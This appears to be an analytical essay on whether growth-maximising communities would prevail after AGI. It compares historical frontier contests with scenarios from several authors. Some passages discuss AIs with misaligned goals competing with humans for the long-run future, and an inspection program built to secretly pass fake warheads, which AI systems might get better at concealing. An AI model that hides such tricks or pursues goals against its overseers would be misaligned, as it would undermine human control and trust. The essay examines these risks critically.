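Early farmers were more often malnourished and ill than foragers, but their land fed more people, and after thousands of years of competition over territory nearly everyone farmed. Assadi uses this example to show how competition can push the world in a direction that hardly anyone would have chosen. He calls such an outcome an evolutionary future and thinks it could happen again after AGI.

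One of his scenarios resembles the farmers' advance across Europe. As civilization spreads through space, communities that use all the resources they find to reproduce and expand gradually outnumber those that use some for other purposes. In another scenario, digital minds do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. Competition favours the hardest workers among them, and over time they lose any trait that doesn't help them compete, possibly including consciousness.

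Assadi names three things that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people would rather avoid, though it might also become a tyranny. Countries could agree on such bans without a common government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least

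P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each of these a probability of one half gets 12.5%. To get below 1%, they would have to be about 79% confident that each safeguard would work even if the earlier ones had failed, or nearly certain that one of them would. Assadi concludes only that it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future, and the formula supports that. The formula doesn't show that expansionist communities would win, because competition might reward skilful alliances more than rapid growth.

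### Copying a rival's methods

A community can copy a rival's methods without sharing its values. Game theorists use a similar idea, called strategy stealing, to prove that in some games the second player has no guaranteed way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use it.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) applies this to contests between people and AI systems with bad goals. It assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could find an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. A group that started with 30% of the world's resources would then end up with about 30%, whatever it valued. It would save, trade and expand as its rivals did, and pursue its own aims later.

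If this assumption holds, expansionist values bring no lasting advantage, because everyone who cares about the outcome expands. In a small precedent, the Ciec Dinka lost land to the Nuer, then adopted initiation markings of their own and kept their remaining land.

Christiano accepts that people who care less about the distant future will put less into competing for it, but he thinks they may suffer only a one-time loss. Suppose people hold 90% of all resources and invest a third of them for the long term, while AIs with other goals invest all of their 10%. People then make 30 of every 40 units of long-term investment, or 75%, and they keep that share if both sides invest equally well afterwards. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could destroy much of the future's potential value. He also pointed out that people can't copy a strategy that is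 too subtle for them to understand.

Copying a rival also fails when the rival values growth for its own sake. Most competitors want resources to use for other ends, so they lose when a race wastes resources. Two such communities racing to settle the galaxy could agree to slow down, but a community that cared only about growing would have no reason to. It would burn most of a star system's resources to reach the next system slightly sooner. A community that wanted to live in that star system could not do the same without destroying the resources it came for.

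Moral limits can also put a community at a disadvantage. To copy the settlers who took Ohio, the Amish would have had to give up their refusal to fight. A community may also fall behind if it has to protect fragile human bodies or insists on thinking through a decision before acting.

None of the historical peoples valued growth alone. Australia's stock farmers probably came closest to acting as if they did, but they wanted land because distant buyers paid well for wool. People with ordinary values can therefore act this way when the market rewards expansion, so it is risky to look for future expansionists only among communities with unusual beliefs.

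### Competition without a single winner

Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, doubts that harsh competition would leave one kind of winner. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet a great many species coexist. An organism with limited energy can't be the best at everything, so different species specialize. Selection also favors organisms that can exploit or counter a very successful species, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

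Suppose a small expansionist community would grow two percentage points a year faster than everyone else if unopposed, but its rivals' countermeasures reduce that advantage by four points multiplied by its share of all resources. The advantage falls to one point when the community holds a quarter of them and to zero when it holds half, at which point its share stops rising.

Beren expects competition to produce cooperation as well, because groups that work together defeat individuals who don't. On this view, kindness and a sense of justice survived because they helped people cooperate and punish cheats, and competing AI systems might develop something similar. This requires agents to have roughly equal power, gain from trade, and remember who betrayed them. They must also find it too hard to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, since otherwise they wouldn't need general rules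 against it.

Rough equality was the condition most often missing when settlers met Indigenous peoples. Beren distinguishes a competitor stronger than any one rival from one stronger than all its rivals together. Even an alliance of Native nations could not hold Ohio against the United States. New Guinea's clans, which were much more evenly matched, fought constantly without any language group taking over the island. The cases therefore fit Beren's argument, but they are reassuring about AGI only if no country or company gets far ahead of the rest.

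### People whose labour nobody needs

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how most people could lose out to a small elite, which it presents as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Powerful people have always depended on others' work, which gave them a reason to keep workers healthy and cooperative. Even a feudal lord needed a steward and a blacksmith. If AI systems and robots did everything, their owners would no longer have that reason.

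They might hardly need the market either. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays staff, so the government has few transactions to tax and less money to support everyone else.

The cases partly support this argument. Colonists who wanted native people's labour had a reason to keep them there, and so did farmers in the Congo Basin who traded with foragers. But being useful did not reliably protect people, as the fate of foragers in German South West Africa shows.

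Carvalho's direct comparison with colonialism concerns the loss of skills. Colonial governments took land and children and attacked religious and economic customs. Many communities lost the role models they needed to continue their old way of life or to succeed in the new one. He thinks AI could cause a similar collapse. If a program improves from outperforming half of human coders to outperforming 85%, students have less reason to learn to code, so the same program might outperform 95% of the next generation. Young people would also have fewer skilled adults to learn from, and firms would have more reason to automate.

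This comparison is less convincing. The Cherokee and Māori successfully adopted many of the settlers' methods while they still held their land. Much of the damage followed confiscation and coercion, so the comparison is weak evidence that better technology alone would cause a collapse. It also doesn't show that faster-growing communities win, since the elite in Carvalho's scenario could be tiny and have no interest in increasing its numbers.

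### Claiming what nobody holds

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill considers what would happen if space were defence-dominant, meaning that territory there was much easier to hold than to take. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them. He thinks defenders' advantage could last in space. The first division of star systems might then be close to permanent, except where owners sold them or gave them away.

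That would end conquest but reward whoever claimed first. If first claimants could keep what they claimed, the groups with the most power when settlement began could hold on to it indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AGI, because sending small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

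In the logistic model, the growth rate (r) largely determines who fills empty land. Unclaimed star systems are similar, except that a speed advantage could matter even more, because faster ships arrive first everywhere beyond a certain distance. Suppose one group's ships travel at 90% of the speed of light, and another's leave ten years later at 91%. The later ships overtake the earlier ones after about 820 light years. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so if whoever reaches a system first keeps it, the faster group would get almost the whole galaxy.

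But no ship can travel faster than light, which limits this advantage. If both groups exceed 99.99% of light speed, the faster one gains at most about one year on the other for every 10,000 light years travelled. A group that left ten years earlier would then stay ahead for about 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the galaxy, and would get most of the galaxy however much the other group wanted to expand.

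If launches take as little energy as MacAskill estimates, a community that cared only about growth would also have less of an advantage, because others could send equally fast ships without giving up much. Strategy stealing should therefore work fairly well in the initial race. But a community that took an extra century to decide whether to go would be at a serious disadvantage.

### Taking what others hold

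Once the land that groups share is full, each group's carrying capacity matters more than its growth rate. After AGI, carrying capacity might be the number of minds a community can run on a given supply of energy. A community whose members needed less energy could keep growing after others had begun to shrink, as Europe's farmers kept growing after the foragers around them had begun to shrink.

This happens in the model because both groups draw on the same resources. If each has its own territory and can keep the other out, the equation becomes

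dNᵢ/dt = rᵢNᵢ(1 − Nᵢ/Kᵢ)

where Kᵢ is the capacity of group i's own territory. The other group's numbers no longer appear, so neither can crowd the other out, whatever its r or K. The neighbours of the Amish are in roughly this position, because the law lets them keep their farms. To displace them, someone would have to buy them out, use force or change the law.

Defence dominance could protect slower-growing communities in place of the law, but only if it were strong enough. Suppose two communities start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year on it. One reinvests 90% of its income and the other 50%, so they grow by 9% and 5% a year. After a century, the first is 42 times as rich as the second. If an attacker had to spend ten times as much as a defender, the slower community would be safe at first but not after a century. It would be safer if all the available resources had owners early on,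 because the faster community would have less room to keep growing.

An advantage in defence can also disappear. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, foragers in the Indian Ocean whom farmers could not reach until ships improved. The sea had protected them without any effort of their own, and they could do little to stop others from building better ships. In space, it may also be much easier to destroy what others have built than to capture it, which would weaken defenders even if distance protected them from invasion.

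### Markets, elections and settler majorities

The philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib are less worried about who claims resources first. In *Liberalism Forever*, they argue that markets can move resources to whoever has the best use for them. When owners hoard a resource, others have a reason to invent substitutes, and democratic governments can break up companies that become too powerful. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages, but neither dominates its world market today.

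MacAskill and others have worried that far-future communities might have nothing to trade. If two communities both want as many resources as possible and don't mind waiting, any exchange that helps one seems to hurt the other. Goldstein and Salib reply that the communities could still specialize. One might design better engines while the other improves computers. Trading these advances would help both expand sooner, and both would gain because more galaxies move out of reach with each year of delay as the universe expands.

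They also expect democracy to correct mistakes, because voters who notice that things are going badly can remove the government without knowing the best policy. Leaders who need millions of votes find it expensive to buy each supporter with private favours, so they have a reason to provide public goods such as schools and research.

New Zealand is a difficult case for this argument. Its land market moved land to people who would pay for it, but those people were settlers, and most Māori sellers received too little to buy it back later. The Native Land Court made the problem worse by letting buyers acquire land one share at a time. Goldstein and Salib would use taxes and transfers to correct unfair results, but voters have to support those policies. Settlers in both New Zealand and the United States could gain more by voting for governments that took land from a minority, and those governments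 could offer the land to many voters at little expense.

Goldstein and Salib could fairly object that nineteenth-century democracies excluded most Native people, so these countries did not test the institutions they recommend. This objection is strong for the United States but weaker for New Zealand, where all Māori men could vote from 1867. Even with seats in proportion to their numbers, Māori would have been easy to outvote. Goldstein and Salib think losers accept an election because they expect chances to win later, but a small permanent minority can't expect that.

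New Zealand's democracy corrected some of its mistakes, but began doing so only after more than a century. A similar delay after AGI could do more harm if early claims in space were permanent.

Goldstein and Salib admit that AI voters could create a majority far faster than immigration did. If every AI had a vote, people who could afford enough computing power could create voters who shared their preferences and in effect buy an election. They suggest voting rules that protect minorities, as in the US Senate, or placing some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary lawmaking. The United States had both a Senate and a constitution in the 1830s, and the Cherokee still lost their homeland. Australia's constitution has recently helped holders of native title, so such limits can work, but only if the government obeys the courts.

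Goldstein and Salib also think that whose values win matters less than many people suppose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumes that a good future requires agents who care about good things to hold at least some power. Goldstein and Salib reply that markets can promote welfare even among selfish traders. But they mostly measure welfare by whether people get what they want, and people can get what they want from a market only if they can pay for it. A community that had lost its resources would have little influence on what others produced.

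### Testing the three premises

The first premise is that differences in growth decided who got the land. The cases support this best where land was empty or had recently lost its people, as on the Dinka pastures after the flood of 1820. Space would offer far more unclaimed territory than any frontier on Earth, and whatever a community can reinvest will still compound. Differences in growth could therefore matter more after AGI than they ever have.

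Births would matter much less after AGI. If machines do nearly all the work and fighting, a community's power depends on the energy and computers it controls. The Amish double in number about every 20 years. A community whose machines doubled every year would have about a million times as many machines as it started with after 20 years, unless communities agreed to cap growth. Copying digital minds or recruiting converts could also increase a community's numbers much faster than births can. Groups with large families today are therefore not obvious candidates to dominate after AGI, unless elections still depend on human numbers.

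The second premise, that the winners grew faster because of their cultures, has weaker support. Australia's settlers had access to British credit, and Bantu-speaking farmers may have had inherited protection against malaria. Luck could be just as important after AGI. Under a finders-keepers rule, people might prevail because their country built the right spacecraft first, whatever their values.

After AGI, however, cultures could become more durable. The French Canadians stopped multiplying because their children didn't want such large families. Assadi and MacAskill both point out that AI systems need not age or die. A community could store copies of an AI with its original goals and use them to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill adds that people may be able to choose their successors' preferences. An expansionist culture would then no longer depend on persuading each new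 generation.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone could fix the world's values in this way, because the best-known argument for it assumes a single institution with uncontested power, which has never existed. This is a good objection to predictions about the whole world, but a community would not need to rule the world to preserve its values on its own territory, and that might be enough to keep it expanding.

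#### Which conditions would return

The third premise is that the conditions of the old contests would hold again. One of them, weak enforcement at the frontier, probably would. Britain could not keep settlers east of the Appalachians in 1763, and a message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the sun. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build a treaty into the goals of all their military and police AIs. These AIs could travel with the settlers and enforce the treaty there without waiting for orders from home.

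Each side would have to trust the other's machines, and Assadi gives a reason this could be difficult. In 2015, a programming contest asked people to write inspection software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The program had to look legitimate while secretly accepting fake warheads as real. The winner hid the trick in a change to the number of bytes the program analysed, which let an object with very little nuclear material pass. Better methods for inspecting software might prevent this, but AI systems could also get better at hiding such tricks.

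Agreements also become harder to keep as one side grows stronger. Assadi describes two countries that agree one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving that country 60% of whatever they dispute, but this would make it stronger, and it might then demand more. Something similar happened in New Zealand as settlers came to outnumber Māori. An agreement about space would therefore work best if it bound the stronger parties before they pulled far ahead. For example, countries could deposit large sums with a third party and lose them if they broke the agreement.

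Unlike Europe's foragers, who could not have negotiated a policy on farming for the whole continent, people today can discuss the rules for space before anyone settles there. Smaller groups have limited competition without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey capped licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and watched each other for cheating. But they were neighbours with similar boats, and foresight helps less when one side expects to gain from expansion.

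Not knowing a rival's methods would probably matter less too. The Dinka took about a generation to copy the Nuer's initiation rite, but a community with access to capable AI might copy a published invention within days. Secret methods would be harder to copy, and copying may not protect a community from a much stronger army, as the Cherokee found.

Disease is the condition least likely to return in the same form. Communities that travel and trade with each other today don't differ in past exposure to disease the way settlers and Indigenous peoples did, and machines don't catch human diseases. Someone could still use an engineered disease as a weapon, but they would be spreading it deliberately rather than as a side effect of contact.

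### Three different predictions

"Expansionist communities will prevail" could mean that they gain a larger share of everything, that others lose what they now hold, or that others cease to exist. These predictions need different evidence.

The most plausible prediction is that the expansionists' share will rise. In the example of the two investors, the community that reinvests less falls from half of all wealth to just over 2% in a century, even though it becomes about 130 times as rich. A small share can still hurt when people bid for something scarce, as Amish farmers and their neighbours do for land in Ohio. The prediction holds only if the gap in growth lasts and others don't copy the expansionists or join forces against them.

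A group with a larger share can take what others hold only if it can turn that share into power. Settlers in New Zealand did so with votes and troops, while in prehistoric Europe, farmers' greater density may have been enough on shared land. After AGI, a group could do so through military strength or a majority of voters. Whether it would succeed depends mainly on who controls enforcement, and much less on how fast the group grows. A community with its own defences would be safer than one that relied on a court whose rulings the majority could ignore.

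The prediction that slower-growing societies generally disappear completely has the weakest historical support. Europe's foraging societies and many New Guinea clans vanished, but Māori, Aboriginal Australians and many Native American nations survived enormous losses, and their populations later grew. Several groups disappeared because their members joined another society, which could happen after AGI without anyone taking their property. A community that kept its members and held an easily defended star system could survive even if its share of the total became negligible.
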